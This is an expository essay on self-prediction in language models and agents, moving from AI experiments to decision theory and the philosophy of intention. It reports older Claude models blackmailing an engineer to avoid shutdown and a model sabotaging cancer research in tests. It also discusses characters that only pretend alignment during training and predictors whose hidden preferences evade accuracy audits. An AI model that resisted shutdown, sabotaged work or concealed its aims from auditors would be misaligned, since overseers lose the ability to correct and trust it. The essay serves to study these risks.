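*Looking Inward* (2024) argues that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. One of its experiments took models with no special training in self-prediction and compared each model's forecasts with its own answers and with other models' answers. If a model has special knowledge of itself, its forecasts should match its own answers better. For most of the models the difference was small. Llama 70B and GPT-4o did predict their own behaviour better than that of other models, but only GPT-4o beat always guessing the most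 common answer, and only barely.

These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They show that a model's fluent description of how it would answer can be a poor guide to its actual answers. A model with poor self-knowledge can still determine whether a forecast of its own output comes true when the forecast and the answer are the same text, because it has no separate behaviour to predict.

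### Mistaking its own moves for evidence

A model can also draw false conclusions from text it has written. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) begins with an error that earlier researchers called an auto-suggestive delusion. In its example, a trader knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so profits from every trade. A model learns from records of the trades but never sees what the trader knew. When it imitates the trader, it buys half the time and sells half the time. After buying, it predicts a profit, because in the records the share always rose after a purchase. But the model buys without knowing whether the share will rise, so it profits only half the time.

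The researchers reproduced this error with a padlock game. The lock's code has 15 switch settings, of which the first ten are always the same and the last five vary at random. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code. When it played, it guessed the last five settings and then predicted that the lock would open. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success scored 1.39. After the researchers retrained the model on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, the gap fell to 0.18. Retraining mainly corrected the model's forecast of what its own moves would achieve, as the share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

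Douglas and colleagues then describe a new problem, in which a model acts as if its later moves will be poor. In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds every time always wins. Starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The best plan is therefore to choose diamonds in all three rounds.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. In one game in eight, they play three diamonds and win. In one game in four, they start with hearts and win. Two-thirds of winning games therefore start with hearts, so if someone asks the model to play as a winner would, it starts with hearts two-thirds of the time. If it started with diamonds, it would play diamonds twice more, because every winning game that starts with diamonds continues that way. Its first move thus reflects how often the random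 players win after each opening, even though the model itself would win after either one.

The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, and train it on those. Each round multiplies the probability of a move by the chance of winning after it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the card game, the odds of starting with diamonds double each round. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any finite game of this general kind, a model that starts by giving every move some probability converges on optimal play.

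Several ways of playing may be optimal, however, and the aim of winning gives no reason to prefer one over another. The table shows their game and a variant in which starting with hearts always wins, making both openings equally good.

| Player | Starts with diamonds, original game | Wins, original game | Starts with diamonds, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Model asked to play as a winner | 33% | 67% | 20% |
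| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% | 20% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% | 20% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% | 20% |

In the variant, the model plays perfectly from the start, and it opens with hearts four times as often as with diamonds because the random players usually spoiled a diamond opening with later mistakes. Retraining does not remove this bias, since both openings now win every time. An observer might mistake the bias for a preference for hearts.

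The researchers also tested retraining on noughts and crosses. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, then asked it to play as a winner against an opponent who moved at random. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it moved first in every retraining game. Even without a request to win, its score when moving first rose from 0.57 to 0.77, so retraining had also made the network predict winning play more often by default.

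They also measured how much the network's moves changed when someone asked it to win. This difference should eventually fall to zero, since a network that already plays to win would make the same moves when asked. It didn't fall steadily over two rounds. When the network moved first, it went from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit.

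### What retraining adds

Companies turn base models into assistants in a similar way. The model writes answers, people or other models grade them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this improves performance partly because a model that has learned from the results of its own answers is less likely to predict as if an expert had written them, or as if someone less capable would finish them.

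The effect depends on which outputs developers keep. If they retrain the model on everything it writes, sampled in proportion to its probabilities, its forecast of its own answers stays the same on average, as in the earlier 70/30 case. If they lower the temperature first, the most common answer becomes more frequent. A temperature of one half squares the odds, so a model that gives blue a probability of 0.7 writes blue about 84 per cent of the time. If retraining reproduced that frequency exactly, repeating the process would raise it to 97 and then 99.9 per cent, even though nobody had judged blue to be a better answer.

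When training keeps only the answers that score well, the model learns a standard set by its developers and comes to predict that its own answers will be good ones. This training does much more than break ties, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether prediction is the best description of the resulting models. But when two answers would earn the same grade, as with the two openings in the card game, earlier influences can still affect which one the model gives.

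### An assistant that nobody had described

In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that something like this happened with the personality of AI assistants. Developers asked models to continue dialogues in which one speaker was a helpful AI, but they specified little about that speaker beyond a few traits, such as being helpful and harmless. In the discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist suggests that most or all of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants were either chosen by people early on, perhaps carelessly, or supplied by models filling in details that nobody had specified.

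One commenter compares a language model continuing its own text to a writer creating dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer knows a lot about the xyzzys' planet and climate, but nothing about how a xyzzy reacts to teasing or which video games it likes. The writer makes up these details, and later lines have to fit them.

Developers made this problem worse by having many assistants describe themselves as systems that predict the next token. To forecast what such a character will say, a model would have to predict what a next-token predictor would say, which is whatever that predictor predicts. nostalgebraist calls this "under-determination via self-reference" and recommends that developers write a much fuller character, who knows that it is an AI but doesn't think of itself as the predictor.

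*the void* also proposes that models fill the gap partly with what people write about AI, including warnings that AI will turn against its makers. Hubinger agreed with most of the essay but objected to this part. If there were only two possible characters, one good and one bad, more writing about dangerous AI might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, and two bits multiply the odds by four. Hubinger argued that later training applies so much more pressure that it outweighs this shift.

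A reply in the comments on *the void* points out that there are more than two characters, and that many would behave well throughout training, including some that are only pretending. If a sincere character and a pretender would write exactly the same answers in training, those answers can't change the odds between them, so the odds stay as pretraining left them, however long training lasts. This is a good answer to Hubinger's two-character model, but it is less clear how well it describes a real network. Another commenter worried that training is "extremely non-Bayesian", meaning that it doesn't weigh hypotheses the way such arguments assume.

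### Changing what models read about AI

Experiments can settle part of this dispute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of their training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AIs noticeably increased the models' bad behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

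Because the researchers controlled the documents, the result shows that writing about AI can cause the behaviour it describes. Outside the laboratory, people also write about what models do, and later models learn from that writing. The result doesn't show where this cycle leads. A reaction function can describe how AI behaves given how writers portray it. Tice and colleagues measured this function for a few chosen portrayals. There may be several self-consistent answers, so that a good reputation and a bad one would each sustain itself. Testing this would require training several generations of models, each on writing about the one before.

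Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the same influence in a commercial assistant. In one test, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Older Claude models sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers concluded that this came mainly from a gap in safety training, rather than from training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it gave the models little guidance for acting through software tools. In those situations, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories.

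To test this, they gave a base model extra documents before its ordinary assistant training. Some discussed the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and others were stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test situations. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Training a model directly on good behaviour had surprisingly little effect by comparison. Kutasov and colleagues used about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations very like the tests, and the model's misbehaviour rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. This may be because many different characters would refuse, but fewer would give those reasons, so the explanations narrow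 down what kind of character the assistant is. The researchers say they lack a full explanation for several of their results.

The researchers also tested whether the documents' effect would survive reinforcement learning. Models trained on the documents kept their advantage, which counts against the strongest form of the objection raised by Hubinger, one of the post's authors. But the reinforcement learning used exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The result doesn't show that the documents' influence would survive rewards that pushed the other way, and the researchers don't claim that it would.

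The models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they didn't simply apply everything they had read about Claude to themselves. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. A model can therefore learn a detailed description of a character without fully using it to forecast its own answers.

None of these experiments shows that a model ranks outcomes. Before the extra training, a model that chose blackmail might write that a shutdown would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal, so it had to act. A system that preferred to keep running could write that, but so could a predictor continuing a story about a ruthless machine. A lower blackmail rate afterward doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the documents could have changed the model's preferences or only the kind of story it expected.

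In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, the researchers changed the name of the AI in the scenario. The model misbehaved much more often under other names than under the name Claude, although the research at stake was the same. A single fixed ranking of the outcomes wouldn't explain that difference. If the model was acting on a preference, that preference changed with the character it was playing.

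## Decision theories that treat actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

The blackmail experiments couldn't separate a model that wants an outcome from one that forecasts a character who wants it. Some theories of rational choice partly remove this distinction by design. In these theories, an agent acts by predicting what it will do, and the prediction comes true because the agent's limbs or motors follow it. Anyone who holds such a theory already accepts that picking one of several self-consistent answers can be a decision, but they still have to explain which answer a rational agent should pick.

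### A leap that depends on confidence

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case in which Bob is about to jump across a chasm. His chance of landing safely equals his confidence that he will, so if he is 30 per cent sure, he has a 30 per cent chance. The reaction function is f(x) = x, as it is for the lamp. Greaves asked what Bob should believe if the only aim is accuracy.

The answer depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose Bob is 30% confident that he will make the jump, and he treats his chance of success as fixed at 30% while he considers other beliefs. None of them has a better expected score. The same is true wherever he starts, so every level of confidence is acceptable on grounds of accuracy. If Bob instead counts the effect of his belief on the jump, certainty of success and certainty of failure score equally well, just as light and darkness did in the lamp example.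 Either way, accuracy gives Bob no reason to prefer making the jump to falling.

Another of Greaves's cases casts doubt on the second way of counting. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting what Charlie believes, and if he expects her to be certain of his guilt, he scrambles the office files so that each statement in them is as likely to be false as true. If Charlie believes the evidence, she gets no penalty on the question of guilt and a penalty of 0.25 on each statement in the files. If she could make herself certain that he is innocent, she would get a penalty of 1 for guilt and none for the files. With more than four statements, the plainly false belief gives the lower total penalty.

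### The most useful of the correct beliefs

Alex Mennen's *When wishful thinking works* (2018) proposes that when an agent could make any of several beliefs true by holding it, the agent may as well hold the one with the best consequences. A patient whose illness responds to placebos, and who knows that the pill is a placebo, should believe that it will work, because the belief will make it work. Bob should likewise be certain that he will make the jump. The rule doesn't permit Charlie's self-deception, because believing in her colleague's innocence doesn't make him innocent.

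Mennen credits the idea to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who also named the fuller version, fixed-point decision theory. Demski (2023) sets out the theory in *FixDT* and credits Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and several others. Instead of starting with a probability for each event, as an ordinary agent does, the agent in this theory starts with a map b from any probabilities p it might adopt to the probabilities it thinks would then be true. This map is the agent's estimate of the reaction function f. If the agent thinks its beliefs have no influence, b returns the same probabilities whatever p is.

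Two rules then determine what the agent believes. The epistemic rule is that p must satisfy b(p) = p, so that the belief doesn't refute itself. The instrumental rule is that among all such p, the agent takes the one with the highest expected utility:

p* = argmax E_p[U], over all p with b(p) = p.

Suppose the startup's reaction function described the founder's own confidence instead of a published forecast. The epistemic rule allows her a confidence of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. She settles on 0.9 if she wants the company to succeed, or on 0.1 if she secretly wants to be rid of it. The reaction function is the same in both cases, and she is equally accurate.

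Mennen considers the objection that the founder should choose complete confidence, which would give her a 95 per cent chance, over the self-consistent belief, which gives her only 90. Mennen replies that if she chooses a belief because it leads to a 95 per cent chance, then 95 per cent is what she really believes, and repeated correction takes that belief down to 90. The reply works for beliefs but not for announcements, because a system that publishes 100 per cent while privately expecting 95 never has to revise anything. Its builders would therefore have to impose the epistemic rule as a rule of honesty.

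### A motor that runs when the robot expects it to

The theory so far has the agent decide twice, once when it settles on its beliefs and again when it acts on them. Demski removes the second step with a robot whose motor is wired directly to its belief about the motor. If the motor runs whenever the robot assigns a probability above 50 per cent to the motor running, then probabilities of 0 and 1 are both self-consistent. If the robot's utility is higher when it moves, it settles on 1, and the motor starts. The robot's actions are the parts of the world that respond to its probabilities, rather than items on a list of available actions. A typist's fingers might similarly respond to what the typist expects them to type.

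If the motor instead runs with exactly the probability p, every p is self-consistent, and the expected utility is

p · U(on) + (1 − p) · U(off).

This is highest at p = 1 whenever running is better than not running. As Mennen points out, choosing the best self-consistent belief then gives the same result as the ordinary rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility. For an agent wired like this, prediction and choice coincide completely, and the familiar theory of choice is a special case of the theory of self-fulfilling belief. (Some philosophers who identify intentions with beliefs about one's own future acts hold a related view.)

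The approach extends to games. Suppose the first player always makes the best response to the second player's strategy, and the second player knows this and picks the best self-consistent belief. Mennen concludes that they will play whichever Nash equilibrium is best for the second player. When both players pick their best self-consistent beliefs, the outcome is less clear, because each would have to know how the other's beliefs would change.

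### What the robot can't find out

So far the robot has known its own wiring. If an engineer has to write the wiring into its map, the theory has little advantage over one that starts with a list of actions, so Demski wants the robot to discover what it controls. It can do this by keeping a weighted average of several maps and increasing the weight of those whose forecasts turn out better.

But the robot observes only whether the motor runs, not what would have happened if it had believed something else. Demski gives the example of a false hypothesis that moves every forecast halfway towards a bad self-consistent answer. For the robot that wants to move, the bad answer is 0, so the hypothesis is h(p) = p/2.

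Suppose the robot gives the true wiring a weight of 0.4 and the halfway hypothesis a weight of 0.6. The combined map has two self-consistent answers, 0 and about 0.57. The robot prefers 0.57, which is above one half, so the motor runs. The probability of this was 1 under the true wiring and only 0.29 under the halfway hypothesis, so by Bayes's rule the weight of the true wiring rises to 0.70. After another run it is 0.85.

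Now start the truth at 0.3 instead. For any forecast above one half, the combined map returns a lower number, so the good answer has disappeared and only 0 is left. The robot forecasts that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses had predicted exactly that. Their weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7 for ever, and the robot never moves, although it would like to and its motor is in perfect order. (Demski's maps have to be continuous, but a steep ramp at one half in place of the jump gives the same result.)

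Ordinary learners also stay ignorant of actions they never try, but they can try one at random. The robot can do that only by adopting a forecast it believes is wrong, which the epistemic rule forbids. Demski compares the problem to a known weakness of futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by betting on their results. Rich traders can bet heavily that an option they dislike would turn out badly. The option is then rejected, the bets on it are cancelled, and the traders get their money back without anyone testing the claim.

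### Stable answers can be learned

The robot has a better chance if the combined map leads it near a stable answer but not exactly onto it. In the earlier bank example, the stable answers were 0.1 and 0.9 and the unstable one was 0.6. If the forecast is 0.15, the true chance of a run is 0.125, so hypotheses that were pulling the forecast down towards 0.1 gain weight on average. If the forecast is 0.65, the true chance is 0.66, so hypotheses that were pulling it back towards 0.6 lose weight on average. Demski concludes, from a sketched argument rather than a proof, that an agent can learn the stable answers but probably not the unstable ones.

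Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of *FixDT*, doesn't see what is so bad about making do with the stable ones, and outlines how the learning would go. An agent watches two switches. It controls one of them, and a fair coin sets the other, but it doesn't know which is which. When it believes that the switch it controls will go up with probability x, the switch goes up with probability

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 · ∛(2x − 1).

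This makes 0 and 1 stable and 1/2 unstable. At first the agent gives equal weight to the two possibilities, so its probability for either switch going up is the average of f(x) and one half. That average equals x when x is about 0.32, 0.5 or 0.68. An agent that wants the switches up will choose 0.68 as its forecast for both. The switch it controls then goes up 85 per cent of the time and the other switch 50 per cent. Ten observations would typically favour the right hypothesis by hundreds to one, and the agent's forecast for the switch it controls rises towards 1.

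Kosoy then replaces the cube root with a cube, which makes 1/2 stable and 0 and 1 unstable. The average now equals x only at 1/2, so both switches go up half the time. The agent has nothing to choose and learns nothing. If it knew which switch it controlled, "certainly up" would be a correct forecast for that switch.

Kosoy's answer seems good enough for motors, because an engineer can pick wiring that makes the useful answers stable, but nobody can pick how depositors react. Demski imagines a television network that reports on bank runs and knows that its reports affect them. It publishes only accurate forecasts, and when several would be accurate it publishes the one with the fewest runs. But that forecast is unstable. There are always about 5 per cent more runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep revising the number upwards. If each week they forecast the number of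 runs that happened the week before, runs double in about 14 weeks. The network's preference for fewer runs makes no difference, because it can't stay at the forecast it prefers.

### Tilting belief towards success

The network's executives respond by telling reporters to publish 10 per cent less than their honest estimate. Each week's runs are then 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times the last week's, so the number halves in about 12 weeks. The idea of biasing predictions comes from active inference, a theory of how brains produce behaviour. According to Demski, active inference and fixed-point decision theory both hold that an agent's movements follow from its beliefs about what they will be. Active inference also biases those beliefs towards success.

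The bias makes good outcomes easier to learn because it changes which answers are stable. Like the lamp, a motor that runs with probability p has no stable answers. Suppose the motor instead runs with probability 0.1 + 0.9p, which is a tenth of the way from p to 1. Then the only self-consistent answer is 1, and repeated correction moves a forecast of 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.595, and on toward 1.

Demski isn't satisfied with putting the bias in either the motor or the beliefs. A motor that leans towards success needs a definition of success, and the harder it leans, the more of the decision it makes. At the extreme, the motor would work out the best action from the robot's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory again. If the bias goes into the beliefs, they stop being accurate, and it is hard to say why they should still be called probabilities. Viewers may also notice that the network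 always reports too few runs and correct for it, in which case the runs go back to rising by 5 per cent a week. Bias therefore works well when a simple device responds to the belief, but much less well when a crowd of people is trying to work out what the forecaster really thinks.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

A separate line of research, on mathematically ideal agents, also arrives at self-prediction. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and searches all possible plans for the one with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues replace most of that search with a prediction of the agent's own actions.

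The Self-AIXI agent has one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour. The self-model is a weighted list of policies, or ways of acting. After each action, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy had given to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the list holds two policies with equal weights, and they gave the action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. To choose its next action, the agent estimates how much reward would follow each available action if it then behaved as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

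Each choice is therefore at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as what the self-model would have done. As the self-model learns to predict these small improvements, the agent expects a better future and makes better choices based on that expectation. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's performance approaches AIXI's. In small experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

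One of the assumptions is, roughly, that the agent's play isn't much further from perfect after moves it seldom makes than after its usual ones. The card game from the previous section shows why this matters. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose Self-AIXI plays the game repeatedly, caring only about the current round of three cards, and its self-model predicts random play after a diamond. It then estimates a one-in-four chance of winning if it opens with a diamond and a one-in-two chance if it opens with a heart, so it opens with a heart every time. In fact it would play perfectly after a diamond, because at each later step it would see that another diamond is best. But it never opens with a diamond, so its self-model never learns this. Like the robot with the motionless motor, the agent has a false belief about itself and never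 does the thing that would correct it.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) consider this kind of assumption ad hoc and replace it with occasional random actions. A few accidental diamonds would be enough to correct the self-model. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes that Self-AIXI needs to explore adequately. Kim and Lee also describe their own agent, which has no model of its environment. It predicts how much reward it will collect after each action and, except when it acts randomly, takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

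Meulemans and colleagues go further than Self-AIXI by using a single model for everything. Their embedded agents hold hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and treat their own actions as evidence about which universe they are in. Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Only two universes are possible, one in which both copies cooperate and one in which both defect. If the agent conditions on cooperating, only the first remains, so it expects 3 instead of 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues say their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

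That sounds like the intern's remark that the Predict-O-Matic must choose among valid predictions, but the order is different. Demski's robot moves because it predicts that it will, whereas Self-AIXI predicts that it will move because it has learned that it tends to choose moving. One version of the embedded agent plans without consulting its self-model. The self-model still becomes accurate as it is updated on the agent's observed actions, provided that the agent's hypotheses give some weight to the universe it is actually in, itself included. The model must also give every action a nonzero probability, because an agent that was certain it would not cooperate could not work out what would follow if it did.

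### Taking the utility away

Each of these theories gives the agent something besides prediction. Fixed-point decision theory and *When wishful thinking works* add a utility function, active inference adds a bias towards success, and the universal agents add reward. Without these additions, the theories don't recommend any action. The robot has to believe either that its motor will run or that it won't, and nothing in the theory favours one belief over the other. With no reward to compare, all of Self-AIXI's actions tie, and its self-model learns whatever habit its tie-breaking rule produces. The agent facing its copy is left with two universes and their prior weights. If those are 70 and 30 per cent, it has an ordinary forecast that it will cooperate with probability 0.7, and a program that drew its action from that forecast would cooperate 70 per cent of the time.

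A predictor with no stated objective can have several self-consistent answers and no utility function to choose among them. Decision theories that treat actions as self-fulfilling beliefs show in detail how a forecast can function as a decision, which supports the claim that the predictor's answer can settle what happens. They don't support the further claim that whatever settles the answer must be a goal. Demski and Mennen needed to add a utility function to get a goal, so having several self-consistent answers is not enough to produce one.

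The theories give a reason to worry about predictors that have acquired a utility without anyone noticing. An agent that follows fixed-point decision theory never makes a forecast it expects to be wrong. If its map is right, an auditor who checks its forecasts against outcomes will find them as accurate as those of a predictor with no preferences, because its preferences affect only which of the accurate forecasts it gives.

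Something like a preference can also enter, less obviously, through an agent's hypotheses. Demski suggests thinking of them as casting votes, since each pushes the combined forecast towards some self-consistent answers and away from others. The halfway hypothesis pushes the forecast towards the motor staying off. If a robot with no utility function gave this hypothesis enough weight, it would sit still as reliably as a robot that disliked moving, and nothing it observed while sitting still would reduce that weight.

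## How philosophers separate predicting from deciding

Demski designed his robot so that forecasting a movement and deciding on it were the same thing, but philosophers have usually distinguished the two in people. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the distinction its modern form in her 1957 book *Intention*. "I'm going to be sick" is normally a prediction and "I'm going to take a walk" is normally a statement of intention, although the two sentences have the same grammar.

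In an example from Anscombe, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butner" but the man's basket contains margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list. The shopper can't, because his mistake was in what he picked up. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas an intention is supposed to make the world match it. A self-fulfilling forecast is hard to classify this way because it seems to do both.

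### Intentions as beliefs that come true

David Velleman has argued since the 1980s that an intention is a belief that comes true because the person holds it. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates Velleman's view with Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman supposes that people have a standing, perhaps unconscious, desire to know what they are doing as they do it. If Tamsin believes that she will stay up, this desire gives her an extra motive to do so.

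Suppose Tamsin's motives for going to bed have a strength of 5, her motives for reading have a strength of 4, and her desire to do what she expects adds 2 to whichever she expects to do. If she believes she will go to bed, going to bed wins 7 to 4. If she believes she will read, reading wins 6 to 5. Either belief would come true. But if she were so tired that her motives for going to bed had a strength of 8, going to bed would win whatever she believed, and only the belief that she will go to bed would come true. Velleman accepts the odd consequence that people can't *decide* to do things they are already that strongly motivated to do.

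Velleman says an agent has "epistemic freedom" when each of several beliefs would come true if she held it, because she can affirm any of them "without risk of being wrong". Evidence doesn't remove this freedom. In a case he adapts from Anscombe, a doctor announces where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse follows the announcement. Even if the doctor had conclusive evidence that the patient would go to the operating theatre, he would still be right if he said the X-ray room, because the nurse would then take the patient there. Velleman thinks people mistake this freedom for an open future.

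Velleman's view is the closest the philosophy of action comes to the claim that picking a self-consistent answer is choosing. But Velleman doesn't count every self-fulfilling belief as an intention. In his lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) describes an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief keeps him awake. He doesn't intend to stay awake, because he has no desire to. Velleman therefore requires that the person hold the belief out of a desire for it to come true.

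So for Velleman, desires break the tie. In later work, he adds that people tend towards the action that makes most sense to them, given what they know about themselves. For example, a tired woman with an early start can easily make sense of going to bed. In *Discussion on the Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman distinguishes reasons of this kind, which justify an action, from motives, which can move a person who has no reason to act.

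*Velleman's spandrel* describes how he derives the human will from two more general traits, curiosity about the surroundings and awareness of being part of them. A curious creature that knows it is part of the world can understand more of the world by doing what it expects to do, so the will arises as a by-product of these traits. But Tamsin could not decide what to do from curiosity alone. If she had no motives for going to bed or for reading, the desire to do what she expects would add 2 to whichever option she expected to take. Either expectation would then come true, and she would have no basis for choosing between them. The accuracy score creates the same kind of tie for the lamp's predictor.

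### Believing without evidence

Rae Langton objects that Velleman turns every intention into an act of faith. Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, begins with William James's climber, who can escape from a ledge only by a terrible leap and has no evidence that he can make it. If he believes he will succeed, he will, and if he doubts it, he will fall. (Greaves's leap has the same structure.)

Holton separates two worries in Langton's argument. The first is whether anyone can form a belief in this way. Suppose the card in a box is whatever colour you believe it to be. Red would be correct, and so would green, but it is hard to see how you would begin to believe either.

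The second worry is whether such a belief would be justified. Fernandes adapts a case of Langton's about a boy called Carlo, who is wondering what Santa will bring him. His mother finds out what he expects and, within reason, buys it. Carlo knows from earlier years that these beliefs come true, so once he believes he will get a bear, he has good evidence that he will. Before that, he has no more evidence for a bear than for a train, so he isn't justified in believing he will get either, and learning about his mother's part wouldn't change that.

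A predictor is in Carlo's position before it answers. Each self-consistent answer is well supported if the predictor gives it, but this doesn't favor one over another. Velleman's "freedom" may therefore describe the tie between these answers well without providing a way to break it.

Langton also thinks that Velleman's theory implies that people are wrong about why they act. If someone asked the shopper whether he put butter in his basket in order to know what he was doing, he would say no, rather than that he hadn't realised this.

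Fernandes raises another objection with the example of a man called Raamy, who is so stubborn that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was going to. He is also too frightened of crocodiles to form that belief, and he knows this. Under Velleman's definition, he has epistemic freedom, but swimming doesn't seem to him like something he could choose. Fernandes concludes that Velleman relies on an unexplained ability to believe things at will. She prefers to explain the feeling of freedom partly by ignorance, because people who are deliberating don't yet know what they will do.

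### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that a person deciding whether to do something can't sensibly assign a probability to doing it. Levi put this as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) works through the main argument, which is about betting. In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. For example, someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain should pay up to 70 pence for a ticket that is worth £1 if it rains.

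Now suppose the ticket is worth £1 if the buyer herself goes for a walk this afternoon. She would slightly rather stay at home, and it would take 30 pence to change her mind. With the ticket she would walk, collect £1, and be 70 pence better off, so she should pay up to 70 pence for it. She knows that she will walk if she has the ticket and stay at home if she doesn't. The ticket is in effect a payment for walking, so its price reflects how much she dislikes the walk rather than 70 per cent confidence that she will go.

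Wlodek Rabinowicz, who rejects the crowding-out thesis, accepts that bets fail to measure these probabilities but denies that people therefore cannot have them. He concludes only that probabilities and betting rates are less closely connected than Ramsey's method suggests. The decision theorist James Joyce agrees that such probabilities are possible, though hard to measure. In his model of deliberation, a person's confidence that she will decide to walk rises and falls with how attractive the walk looks, and when she becomes certain, she has decided. Like Velleman, he thinks these beliefs are justified because they are self-fulfilling, so each rise in confidence provides evidence that supports it.

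Joyce agrees with his opponents that "I will probably do this, so I should" is a fallacy. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, describes one way that reasoning from such a probability goes wrong. Suppose you are in bed, think you will probably stay there, and take this as a reason to get up. If it persuades you, you are no longer likely to stay in bed, so that reason no longer holds.

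In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell isn't sure that such reasoning is always fallacious. She imagines a rebel called Bob, who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. If a machine shows him a probability of at least one half that he will do something, he doesn't do it. Otherwise, he does. The machine is 99 per cent accurate when Bob can't see its forecasts, but any forecast it shows him will be inaccurate. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, a prediction seems to be a good reason for him to act.

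Askell concludes that deliberation *limits* prediction. Even with complete information about a person who never chooses at random, an accurate forecast isn't always possible. She doesn't find this very troubling, because it happens in cases where the forecast affects what the person does.

If Bob instead enjoyed doing what the machine predicted, either forecast, 0 or 1, would be correct. The machine's answer would then determine what he did, but he would still be deciding, and his reason would be that he wanted to match the forecast.

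Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce calls the agent's view of her own choice a special kind of belief and Ramsey would call it an intention, but they agree that ordinary evidence doesn't govern it in the usual way. Liu and Price also show how easily the thesis fails under a different definition of an agent. Suppose a person carries a phone assistant that forecasts her choices from her "likes", purchases and restaurant bookings. If she and the phone together count as one agent, that agent has a forecast of its current choice, contrary to the thesis.

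According to Liu and Price, both sides rely on a feature of thought that the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally think about what is worth doing. You come to know what you will do by deciding rather than by gathering evidence about yourself.

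Liu and Price contrast deliberation with tossing a coin that has "heads" written in a sentence on one face and "tails" in a sentence on the other, each describing how the coin landed. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed that way, yet nobody would say that the coin had chosen. An observer can also still have evidence about the result beforehand, perhaps that the coin is biased. A statement must therefore be more than self-fulfilling to count as a decision.

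### Predicting later choices

The crowding-out argument covers only the choice a person is making now, as White points out and Levi himself emphasises. People often have to predict their later choices. White's example is a phone call on Mother's Day. The best plan would be to call your mother and be kind, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel once she is on the line. White thinks you should probably not make the call, even though nothing prevents you from being kind.

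There is something evasive about merely predicting one's own conduct, however. White describes a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting what he will do, not defending it. White thinks the friend is failing to take responsibility for a choice that is his to make.

White proposes a constraint against opportunism to separate managing a weakness from giving in to it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later. The constraint forbids him to reason that he might as well tell it now and enjoy being popular. It does allow him to tell it now to limit the harm if he expects to blurt it out later, when it would do far more damage. He predicts in both cases that he will betray his friend, but he acts on that prediction for different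 reasons.

### Two questions and two sets of reasons

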